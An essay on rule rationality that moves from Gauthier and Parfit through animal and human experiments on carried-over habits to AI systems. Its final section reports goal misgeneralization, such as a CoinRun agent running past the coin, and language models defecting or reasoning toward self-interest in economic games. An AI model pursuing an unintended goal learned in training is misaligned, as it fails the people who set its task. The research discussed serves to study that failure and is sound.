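The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that sometimes makes people act against their own interests, but he denied that this makes the resulting acts rational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The second person's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and they succeed. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless given a coconut. If the second person ignores this threat, both will die.

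Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has made their lives worse. MacIntosh (2022) finds a similar condition in the 1994 paper: it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect to end up worse off than if you had never formed it. This condition allows the farmer to return the help, since the farmer gets 3 instead of the 0 they would have got without giving the assurance. It rules out the islander's refusal to hand over the coconut, because the islander dies and would have been better off never intending to ignore threats.

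Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats had already saved the islander's life. The islander is still better off for having acquired the disposition, so Gauthier's revised view implies that it is rational to ignore a threat over a coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that a disposition must be good to have at the moment of acting. But then the retiring farmer no longer has a reason to help, because being trustworthy stopped being useful as soon as the neighbour finished work.

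Another of Parfit's examples separates the disposition from the act more sharply. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows what it does, and realises that threats are now useless, so taking the drug was wise. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Since the robber already knows he is insane, burning them achieves nothing. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational anyway, because the act comes from a useful disposition.

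This is a strong objection to the general principle, and it resembles Smart's complaint about rule worship. It is weaker against Gauthier's point about the harvest. A farmer who accepts Parfit's view and can't hide it may have to harvest alone. Parfit answers that people may then benefit from believing Gauthier's theory, but that this would not make the theory true.

*Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, which defends a revised version of Gauthier's approach, accepts that intuitions about examples don't settle the matter. It proposes judging theories by how well they serve the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality. Those purposes vary. Parents deciding which habits to encourage in a child have good reason to compare dispositions, but someone advising a responder who has been offered $20 has to compare acts.

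### A responder who knows the game is one-shot

A responder in Aumann's game who is offered $20 out of $100, and who fully believes that the game is anonymous and happens once, is like the farmer bound for Florida in one respect, since neither has a future relationship to protect. But the neighbour helped because of the farmer's assurance, whereas the proposer knows nothing about this particular responder and has already made a low offer. The responder's willingness to refuse has therefore brought them no benefit in this game.

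The implications of Gauthier's theory depend on how broadly one describes the responder's disposition. If the disposition is an intention to refuse low offers in this game, acting on it leaves them with nothing instead of $20, and the 1994 condition rules it out. If it is a general pride that has won them $500 in better deals over the years, they are still $480 ahead after refusing. Refusing then passes the same test as the islander's refusal to give up the coconut and is open to the same objection.

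Parfit would tell the responder to take the $20. The responder could still be glad to have a temper that makes people treat them fairly elsewhere, and could even choose to keep it.

McClennen's argument gives the responder less reason to refuse than one might expect. Most responders never made a plan, and inheriting a habit doesn't amount to making one. Even if this responder did plan for all their bargaining, they can recognise an anonymous one-shot game, so the best plan would have included accepting low offers there, and keeping to it means taking the money. Being resolute requires them to refuse only if they could not have included that exception, or if including it would have lost them more in other bargaining than it gained.

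### Explaining, excusing and recommending

To explain a refusal, we only need to show where the responder's pride came from and how the offer triggered it. To excuse it, we also need to show why the responder shouldn't be blamed, perhaps because anger overwhelmed them or they had no chance to learn a better rule. To recommend it, we need to show that they should refuse. Parfit makes a similar distinction about an islander who can't bring themselves to hand over the coconut. The strength of the disposition may protect the islander from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make the act rational.

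Aumann mainly offers an explanation. He calls the refusal of $20 irrational, so he is not recommending it. His description of rule rationality as subconscious could support an excuse for it, although he doesn't develop one. He goes further when he concludes, as in the 2019 lecture at Georgia Tech, that people on the whole act rationally. An account of how their rules evolved can't support that favourable judgment on its own.

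A responder who has read Aumann knows that their anger evolved for other situations, and can ask what they would lose by overruling it. Suppose their pride wins them $3,000 a year in better deals, and accepting one insulting offer would weaken it enough to lose 1% of that. They would then lose $30 a year to gain $20 once, so refusing would be act rational after all. A single anonymous game seems unlikely to do that much damage, but someone who played such games every day might reasonably worry about it.

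## Do experiments show rules being carried into the wrong situation?

When Aumann explains a refusal by a rule that works well elsewhere, he makes a factual claim about where the rule came from. The refusal can't support that claim. One can suppose that people who refuse $20 learned to bargain where toughness worked, but one could equally suppose that people who accept it grew up where it was best to take whatever they could get. To test the claim, an experimenter has to identify the environment that shaped the rule without relying on the act to be explained, and then see whether people still follow the rule where another act would pay more.

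Few experiments meet this standard. It is easiest to meet when the experimenter creates the environment.

### Environments built in the laboratory

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand randomly assigned people to one of two environments, where they played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. In both environments, each player got 4 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a lone cooperator got nothing. In the cooperative environment, a lone defector got 5, and each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another with the same partner. In the uncooperative environment, a lone defector got 6, and the chance of another round was only one in eight.

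Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then always defects. In the cooperative environment, you gain 1 point by defecting but lose 3 points in each later round, and there are seven later rounds on average. In the uncooperative environment, you gain 2 points and lose an average of about 0.4 points in total. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in the first environment but not in the second.

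After about 50 rounds, the 96 participants played four anonymous one-shot games, including the ultimatum, dictator and public goods games. People from the cooperative environment were substantially more generous. The dictator game is the most informative, because the recipient makes no choice for the giver to predict. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated that part online with recipients who had not played the earlier games, so the givers could not have been repaying former partners. Peysakhovich and Rand had also given the other group a larger starting sum, and people from the cooperative environment finished the first stage with slightly less money, so greater wealth does not explain their generosity.

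In a second experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. In both experiments, the environment had much less effect on people who did well on a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. This fits the explanation that the environment changed people's habits and the more reflective people overruled them.

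These experiments come closest to a real test of any on this subject, but the first is small. Peysakhovich and Rand assigned whole sessions to one of two environments, and there were only six sessions. Six sessions can be divided evenly between two environments in 20 ways, so all three sessions from one environment would come out ahead of all three from the other by chance one time in ten. The second experiment and the online version make a coincidence less likely.

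In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) found that people can also drop a habit quickly. They had 168 people play both long and short games, with the same chances of another round, and varied which came first. When people moved from short games to long ones, cooperation rose from 18% to 55% in a single round. When they moved from long games to short ones, it fell only from 48% to 40% at first, but then declined quickly.

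People who started with the short games initially cooperated about as often as people who had just finished the long ones. Arechar and colleagues suggest that coming to short games from daily life is similar to coming from long games. If so, newcomers bring a cooperative habit, as both Aumann and Binmore think, but lose it within a few games once they see the results.

Arechar and colleagues also had everybody play a dictator game at the beginning and end of the session. On average, people gave about 25 points out of 100 the first time and 19 the second. The order of the other games made no difference. People who had just finished the long, cooperative games gave 18.95 points, and people who had just finished the short ones gave 19.58. Everybody had played both kinds of game, so the effects may have cancelled out, and this doesn't count as a failed replication. But the result doesn't support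 the idea that people simply carry over whatever they did last.

*Spillover modes in multiplex games* cites several other experiments in which people who had played repeated games that favoured cooperation then cooperated more in one-shot games. Arechar and colleagues describe an experiment in which sellers who had been able to talk to each other remained much better at keeping prices high after the experimenters stopped them from talking.

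Habits can also spread between games that people play at the same time. In 2012, Jenna Bednar and colleagues had people play two games at once against different opponents. According to Arechar and colleagues, people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when the other game was Hawk–Dove, in which each player does best by being aggressive while the other gives way. In the same year, Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel published an experiment in which people faced a changing set of games over 100 rounds. People generally reached the Nash equilibrium when there were only a few games or when they could see how opponents had behaved. With many games and no such information, they extrapolated from one game to another and settled on non-equilibrium behaviour. This fits the theories in which people group games because they have too little experience of each.

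### Impatient blue jays

Researchers can't assign animals an evolutionary past, but they can study how a species feeds in the wild and work out which rules would do well there. In a common laboratory test, a pigeon or rat chooses between a small meal soon and a larger one later. The animals often take the small meal even when waiting would get them more food in the long run. *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* (Stevens and Stephens, 2010) describes a 2001 experiment in which Stephens and D. Anderson tried to find out why.

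Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays two versions of the same problem. In the usual version, a jay waited for the trial to begin and then chose between two food pellets after a short delay and four after a longer one. The other version was like feeding in a patch, such as a tree with insects under its bark. The jay waited, hopped forward and received two pellets after the short delay. It could then stay for two more or go back and start again. Leaving gave the jay the same food in the same time as choosing two pellets in the usual version, and staying gave it the same as choosing four.

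The table uses one set of delays from the experiment: 90 seconds between trials, 5 seconds before the small meal and 60 before the large one.

| | Pellets | Total time | Pellets per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small meal, or leaving** | 2 | 95 seconds | 1.26 |
| **Large meal, or staying** | 4 | 150 seconds | 1.60 |

Suppose a jay follows the short-sighted rule "choose whatever brings food fastest from now on". In the usual version, it can have two pellets in 5 seconds or four in 60. It takes the two and gets about a fifth less food than it could. In the patch version, it can stay and get two more pellets in 55 seconds, or leave, wait for the next trial and get two in 95 seconds. It stays, which is the better choice.

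If the wait between trials is only 30 seconds, a jay that leaves gets its next two pellets in 35 seconds. A jay following the rule now leaves, which is again the better choice. The rule always works in the patch version, because staying raises the jay's average feeding rate exactly when the extra pellets come faster than pellets from a new patch.

Across 12 combinations of delays, the jays usually made the better choice in the patch version. In the usual version, they took the small meal far more often and responded only weakly to how much food each choice brought in the long run. Bourgeois-Gironde (2012) reports in *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* that when the small meal took 5 seconds, a longer wait between trials made jays more willing to stay in the patch but less willing to choose the large meal in the usual version. A longer wait makes the large meal relatively more rewarding in both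 versions, so the jays' choices in the usual version shifted in the wrong direction.

Stevens and Stephens point out that the short-sighted rule, which compares only the short intervals, could in principle even get a jay more food than a full calculation. Animals judge short intervals more accurately than long ones, so 3 seconds and 5 seconds are easier to tell apart than 11 and 13. A jay that included the 8 extra seconds in both intervals would make more mistakes.

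This explanation meets the requirement for a real test fairly well, because biologists already had evidence of patch feeding that was independent of the jays' impatience. They had studied it in many species and found that animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away. *When is it adaptive to be patient?* supports the other half of the argument, that animals in the wild rarely face anything like the usual test.

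*Choice and context* (Stephens and McLinn, 2003) directly tested the explanation's claim that jays use the same rule in both versions, and the results did not support it. Stephens and McLinn concluded that if the jays use a single rule, it is probably more complex than the one proposed. They did find that jays in a patch treat travelling time and searching time as one delay, as the original explanation requires. The 2001 experiment therefore shows that jays choose better when a problem resembles natural feeding, but it doesn't establish which rule they follow.

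### Other animals, and people

Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, repeated the comparison with six pigeons. Like the jays, the pigeons took the small meal in the usual test and stayed in the patch when staying brought more food. But they also stayed in another version where staying brought the smaller reward, even when both rewards took 60 seconds to arrive. Their success in the first patch test therefore came from a preference for staying rather than from being especially good at patches.

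Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that staying suits pigeons because one grain of wheat is usually near others, whereas jays store food in many places and are used to moving on. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. To test it, someone could first sort species by how their food is distributed and then predict which ones would stay. The pigeons may also have stayed because of the lights in the apparatus. Staying kept on a light they associated with food, and leaving turned on a light that meant a 40-second wait.

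In one comparison, researchers did use habitat to predict how patient animals would be. Animals in a rich habitat should be quicker to move on, because they can expect to find more food soon. Bonobos eat more of the plants that are plentiful where they live, while chimpanzees depend more on fruit, which is scarcer. As predicted, captive bonobos were less patient in the usual test, waiting an average of 74 seconds for a meal three times as large, compared with 123 seconds for chimpanzees. But the researchers tested only five animals of each species, and the two species differ in much more than diet.

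It is also hard to tell whether an impatient animal is making a mistake. In the pigeon experiment, the supposedly impulsive choice yielded more food per minute. The wait between trials was always 40 seconds, so a pigeon that took two helpings after 5 seconds got 2.7 helpings a minute, while one that waited 60 seconds for four got 2.4.

Suter, Radford and Houston, in *Self-control* (2026), take this further by including the time and energy that animals use in eating. In their marmoset example, the larger meal has three times as much food but takes 18 seconds to eat instead of 8. They calculate that a marmoset should take the small meal if the large one is more than 6 seconds away. Real marmosets waited about 14 seconds, which is too patient by this calculation. But the calculation leaves out the time between trials, because many animals ignore it. If that time were 30 seconds and the marmoset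 counted it, the large meal would be worth a delay of up to about 66 seconds. Leaving it out may help to predict what animals do, but the calculation then doesn't show how much food they lose by following the short-sighted rule.

People seem to resemble the jays to some extent. In *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, Carter, Pedersen and McCullough (2015) offered students 25 cents soon or 50 cents later, with delays taken from the jay experiment. In one experiment, 216 students walked between computers to collect the money, and in another, 163 stayed in their seats. In both, when the problem took the form of staying or leaving, students' choices were closer to the ones that earned the most per minute. A programming error gave some students in the first experiment the wrong waiting time, although the researchers' checks suggested that it didn't affect the conclusion. Gomes-Ng and colleagues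 also cite a 2018 study that found no difference between the two versions in people.

### Bees that keep checking

Aumann's bee example comes from unpublished work, but *Bees in two-armed bandit situations* (Keasar, Rashkovich and colleagues, 2002) reports a similar experiment. 72 bumblebees, tested one at a time, each made 300 visits to a set of ten blue and ten yellow artificial flowers. Each flower held a drop of sugar water. After a bee emptied a flower, a computer refilled it with a fixed probability, which in most versions depended on the flower's colour. In one version, the probability was 80% for one colour and 20% for the other.

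A bee that knew these probabilities would visit only the better colour. The bees gradually came to prefer it, and most had settled into a pattern by about the 200th visit. But they kept visiting the other colour too, unless it never refilled. If a bee made 80% of its visits to flowers that had food 80% of the time and the rest to flowers that had food 20% of the time, it would find food on 68% of visits instead of 80%.

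The biologist Bernd Heinrich suggested in 1979 that bees sample other flowers because the amount of nectar in a meadow changes. A bee that never checked would miss a better source. A later model of this trade-off predicted that bees should check more when the two sources are similar, since it then takes more visits to learn which is better. Keasar and colleagues found this pattern in bees from colonies with no experience of flowers, so the bees could not have learned the habit in a meadow.

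The environment is therefore known independently, but the extra visits may not be mistakes. A bee can't know that the experimenter will keep the probabilities fixed for all 300 visits, so checking may be the best act given what it does know. The bees also seem to have used more than a simple rule of thumb, so if they inherit a rule here, it is a rule for how to learn. Keasar and colleagues considered rules such as "change colour after several empty flowers in a row", but a model in which the bee updates its estimate of each colour after every visit fitted better.

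### Do people cooperate more when they hurry?

David Rand and his colleagues have also tried to test habits that people bring from everyday life. If cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life and they cooperate by default, as in Bear and Rand's model, they should cooperate more when they have little time to think. In 2012, Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more in a one-shot public goods game if they had to decide within 10 seconds than if they had to wait at least that long. In 2014, Rand and colleagues combined 15 of their own time-pressure experiments and again found that time pressure increased cooperation on average, although the effect varied a lot and depended partly on people's previous experience of such games.

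Other researchers found no effect. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. Among all participants, contributions differed by less than half a percentage point between the hurried and delayed groups. But about two-thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded those who broke the time limits, as the original study did, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more than the delayed group.

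Leaving out people who missed the deadline, as the second figure does, can create a difference where none exists, even though those people were not really hurrying. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, and the other half decide slowly and give 40%, whatever the time limit. The delayed group contains both types and gives 50% on average. If only the quick deciders in the hurried group meet the deadline, that group appears to give 60%. The gap of 10 percentage points comes from excluding the slow deciders, since hurrying changed nobody's behaviour.

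Later meta-analyses have not resolved the doubts about the hypothesis. Rand found in 2016 that encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation in one-shot games. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments in which researchers had told people to rely on emotion. People given that instruction may guess that the experimenter wants them to be kind.

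These results count against one version of the theory, in which habits are quick and cooperative and reflection makes people selfish. Other explanations based on habit remain possible, since a person can think for a minute and still follow a habit. Even a clear positive result would have been weak support for Aumann, because the experimenters assumed that cooperation had benefited people in their everyday lives and did not measure whether it had.

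Giving people more experience of anonymity comes closer to a real test, because the researchers create part of the relevant experience themselves, though they still have to assume what people's earlier experience was like. In *Behind the Paper*, a group of researchers describe inviting people to the laboratory twice to share money with anonymous strangers and make private donations to charity. If generosity is a habit from everyday life, it should weaken as people get used to a place where it brings no reward. The researchers titled their paper "Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation".

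### People who choose rules

People may also like following rules even when no past environment explains it. In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) gave 324 people 30 investment problems. In each, people divided a budget among two, three or six imaginary companies whose shares had different prices. Every company was equally likely to win, and only the winner's shares paid anything. Buying only the cheapest shares gave the highest average payment, while buying the same number of shares in every company guaranteed some payment.

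People made ten of these decisions one at a time. For another ten, they designed a single rule, which the computer applied to every problem. They then chose which method to use for the last ten. The computer offered only a limited range of rules, so anybody with clear preferences would almost certainly have done better by deciding case by case. Yet two-thirds chose to use a rule (79% of the online workers and 49% of the students).

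They don't seem to have chosen a rule to save effort. About as many chose one with two companies (68%) as with six (70%), even though people found it harder to decide case by case when there were more companies. The share whose choices were consistent fell from 78% with two companies to 50% with six.

Some of the rules can lead to choices that contradict each other. Suppose someone with 450 to spend buys equal numbers of shares in every company whose price is no more than twice the lowest. When three companies' shares cost 6, 12 and 14, they buy 25 shares in each of the first two. When the prices are 8, 9 and 16, they buy about 13.6 shares in all three. The first purchase would have cost only 425 at the second set of prices, and the second would have cost about 436 at the first set. In each problem, they could have made the other purchase and had money left over. No utility function that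 increases with the number of shares can make both choices best.

Halevy and Mayraz report that 72% of the people who chose to use a rule picked one that matches no simple utility function. This includes the 17.5% who bought the same number of shares in every company, which Halevy and Mayraz elsewhere describe as equivalent to infinite risk aversion. If infinite risk aversion counts as a simple utility function, the figure falls to about 55%.

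Halevy and Mayraz say that their investors' rules are different from Aumann's. Aumann's rule follower has a definite goal, which the rule usually achieves but sometimes doesn't. Halevy and Mayraz think their investors had no settled view of how much risk was worth taking, and adopted a reasonable rule because they had no precise goal to maximise. If so, no other act would have been better than following the rule, and the experiment can't show a rule failing. It raises a different problem for Aumann, because nobody can calculate V(r), the average payoff from a rule, for a person who hasn't decided what the payoffs are worth.

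People also seem to use a few rules when nobody offers them any. In *Decision Rules in Choice Under Risk*, Seror (2026) analysed the choices of 686 people who had each chosen between pairs of lotteries at least 500 times. About two rules per person were enough to account for the choices, and for 64% of people the rules fit more closely than they plausibly would if the person had chosen at random. The most useful rule for explaining the choices was to judge a lottery by its most likely prize. Someone following it would prefer a 60% chance of $10 to a certain $8, although the gamble pays only $6 on average. Seror takes no position on whether such rules are good or where people got them.

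People will even follow a pointless rule that costs them money. In 2025, Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo published online experiments with about 14,000 people, in which between 55% and 70% obeyed such a rule, even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody. The researchers explained much of this by respect for rules and by what people thought others did and expected. People may also have learned to obey rules without asking why, because doing so usually keeps them out of trouble. Testing this would require comparing people whose lives had rewarded obedience to different degrees.

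### Giving at a bus stop

If generosity in the laboratory is a habit from everyday life, people should also be generous in everyday life. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested this in 2013 by running a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas without telling people it was an experiment. A man who said he was in a hurry gave casino chips to somebody waiting, while another stranger stood nearby. Nobody shared the chips with the stranger, even when the man mentioned they could. People who knew they were in an experiment gave about as much as people usually do in the laboratory.

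This is difficult to reconcile with a general habit of sharing windfalls with strangers. Aumann could reply that the laboratory triggers a different rule, such as "be fair when somebody asks you to divide money and may judge how you do it". This is plausible and would explain why people became generous once they knew about the experiment. But it is not the general sharing rule that would have applied at the bus stop, and it makes laboratory giving a response to being studied. The result is also little help in explaining refusals in the ultimatum game, because nobody at the bus stop received an insulting offer.

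## Do AI systems carry rules from training into new situations?

Researchers who study people usually have to guess which situations shaped the habits their subjects bring to an experiment. The developers of an AI system choose its training situations, so in principle they can find out whether a rule that did well in training goes wrong in other situations.

### Training as the selection of a rule

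In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It starts with a policy, the field's term for a rule, which assigns a probability to each possible act in each situation. The system tries acts in many training situations and receives a numerical reward for the results. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make acts that brought higher rewards more likely. This tends to raise the average reward over the training situations, which is V(r) with reward as the payoff. Training therefore evaluates the policy ex ante, but the finished system applies it case by case, sometimes in situations that training never included.

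Training doesn't compare all possible policies. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can stop at one that is better only than its near neighbours. The reward also measures what the developers were able to score, which may differ from what they or the users want. Natural selection similarly favours whatever leaves descendants.

Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have a more mixed training history. Developers first train them to predict an enormous amount of existing text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's preferences or on whether an answer is correct. Only reinforcement learning selects behaviour by its payoff. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations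 from its training history, which is the question Aumann's theory raises about people.

Training can also select the policy of working out which act is best and choosing it. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reward them for getting hard problems right. If this training produces that policy, the model follows a rule and decides case by case at the same time. It can still choose badly, but the error will come from how it reasons or what it treats as its goal.

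### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example of a trained policy failing in a new situation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to start at the left of each level, dodge enemies and obstacles, and reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

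Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. In one experiment, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level. The average reward could not favour either policy because they differed only in levels that never arose in training.

A little variety in training can be enough for an agent to learn a goal rather than a rule that usually achieves it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level, and the agent then learned to find it anywhere. But an agent that had to find cheese in a maze kept heading for the top right-hand corner until the training mazes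 spread the cheese over quite a large area around that corner.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good rule. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare such habits to people's taste for rich food, which evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

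*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training situations fit both the intended goal and an unintended one, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. If a model begins as a mixture of policies, reinforcement learning should amplify those that get more reward on the training tasks. Policies that get equal reward on those tasks can all remain, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere.

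These examples all involve a change of environment. They show leftover habits, so they do not test Aumann's claim that a rule can be worth having in its own environment even if it sometimes leads to bad acts.

### One-shot games, with and without reasoning

Language models have now played most of the games that economists give to people. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game in a group of four. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, and in 33 of 100 when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning.

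Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, one of each pair with reasoning and one without. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1** | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| **Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking** | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| **DeepSeek: V3 → R1** | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
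| **Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking** | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek's V3 seldom cooperated in the first place. Some of the paired models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The experiment with GPT-4o alone avoids this problem, but GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Some of the fall may therefore come from a goal that the model added.

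Reasoning did not consistently make models more selfish in the ultimatum game. The smallest share that a model would accept averaged 10% for GPT-4o and 7% for o1, a difference that could be due to chance. For DeepSeek, it rose from 10% without reasoning to 22% with it. R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet as a responder in the ultimatum game it would reject an offer of a fifth of the money.

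Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. People in a similar experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which does not have built-in reasoning, gave 18.7 and GPT-4o gave 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4, and its contributions eventually fell to zero.

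But more reasoning did not always reduce giving. OpenAI's o3-mini has three reasoning settings, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, so it may not be reliable. Still, if reasoning itself made models stingy, the average should have fallen between the lowest and middle settings.

More recent models mostly defect in one-shot games whether or not they reason. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off, nearly always defected.

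### What is the best act for a model?

Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. Defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the best way to follow that instruction, so GPT-4o's cooperation is what needs explaining.

Without such an instruction, it is unclear which act would be a mistake, because a model has no obvious use for points that a student could exchange for money. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal, and o1-mini still reasoned that it should contribute nothing to maximise its own payoff. Training may have rewarded it for treating each task as a problem with a score, and it may have carried this rule into a game where nobody had asked for a high score. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but developers could do so by training similar models with different kinds of reward and giving them the same game.

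This also complicates the comparison with human deliberation. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) sets out the hypothesis behind the time-pressure experiments described earlier, that people cooperate by intuition and act more selfishly in one-shot games when they stop to think. Li and Shirado see the same pattern in language models.

Similar results in GPT-4o and people may have different causes. GPT-4o's cooperation fell by 63 percentage points when it reasoned, whereas the evidence for any effect in people is weak. A person who has to decide within 10 seconds can still think a little, while a model that answers directly writes out no reasoning. There is also no evidence that GPT-4o learned to cooperate by playing repeated games in which cooperation was rewarded.

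Tewolde and colleagues suggest that recent models defect even without reasoning because developers now train them on reasoning that earlier models wrote. If so, these models have learned as a habit what earlier ones worked out step by step. Defection would then be their intuitive response, the reverse of the hypothesis that humans cooperate intuitively.

### Repeated games and last rounds

In a repeated game, a model that looks far enough ahead has a reason to cooperate. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues formally that an agent should generally fail to sustain cooperation if it predicts only its partner's next move and chooses the best reply, but should succeed if it works out the partner's strategy and compares whole plans.

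Repeating a game can change which act is best, as in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points, mutual defection earned each 1, and a lone defector got 3. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Against a partner who never forgives, defecting therefore gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in each later round, of which there are four on average. Across all four games, repetition moved the models' average payoff about 59% of the way from the universal defection payoff to the full cooperation payoff. The models' stated reasons mostly concerned their own points, so they seem to have changed their behaviour because the best act had changed.

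The models did much worse when they met a new partner each round and could see how that partner had treated others. Average payoffs then went only 32% of the way to the payoff from full cooperation, and 23% when the models also received records of the partner's earlier partners. Cooperation rose when another round became less likely, which is hard to explain as careful calculation.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, play ten rounds against a partner who defected once and then always cooperated. After the defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round. When they instead told it exactly what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. So what looked like a fixed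 rule depended on what GPT-4 had been told about its partner.

The last round of a game with a known length is a sharper test, because cooperation can no longer earn anything. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, telling them the number of rounds and labelling the options with arbitrary letters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

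Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but a simpler rule could produce the same figure. Across the cooperation games, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. If opponents cooperated in 59% of ninth rounds, these habits alone would lead Opus 4.6 to cooperate in about 57% of tenth rounds. Claude may simply have kept returning favours in the tenth round, even though doing so could no longer benefit it.

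That would closely parallel Aumann's responder, who refuses a bad offer when refusing cannot bring a better one, but the data can be read in other ways. The newest models in the study met each fixed opponent only once in each game, and the sample prompt Affonso prints includes no goal. A model that gives weight to the other player's points, or to the total, would also cooperate in the last round.

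In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a last round more directly on 21 versions of small open models. They gave each model the same record of earlier play and told it either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In the public goods game, the models contributed 74% of the time in the final round and 73% when the game was likely to continue. A player who understood the difference and wanted points would have contributed less in the final round.

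In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave each model the same decisions with and without the record of earlier play. In the final round, models that could see the record contributed 12 to 16 percentage points less on average, depending on their stage of training. Others' past behaviour doesn't affect which act earns most in a final round, so this seems to be a habit of retaliating even when it's too late to help. But the effect varied so much between model families that it may not be general. The models did take the future into account when they had to share a limited resource, holding back 15 percentage points more often if another round was likely.

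### Where might the habits come from?

If a model cooperates when another act would earn it more points, we can call this a misfire in Aumann's sense only if we show that cooperation earned more reward in training. There are several other possible explanations.

The model may be imitating people, who often cooperate and praise cooperation in the text it was trained on. But imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though developers train their models on much of the same text. Models also enforce cooperation differently from people. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, they mostly rewarded each other, whereas people mostly punished.

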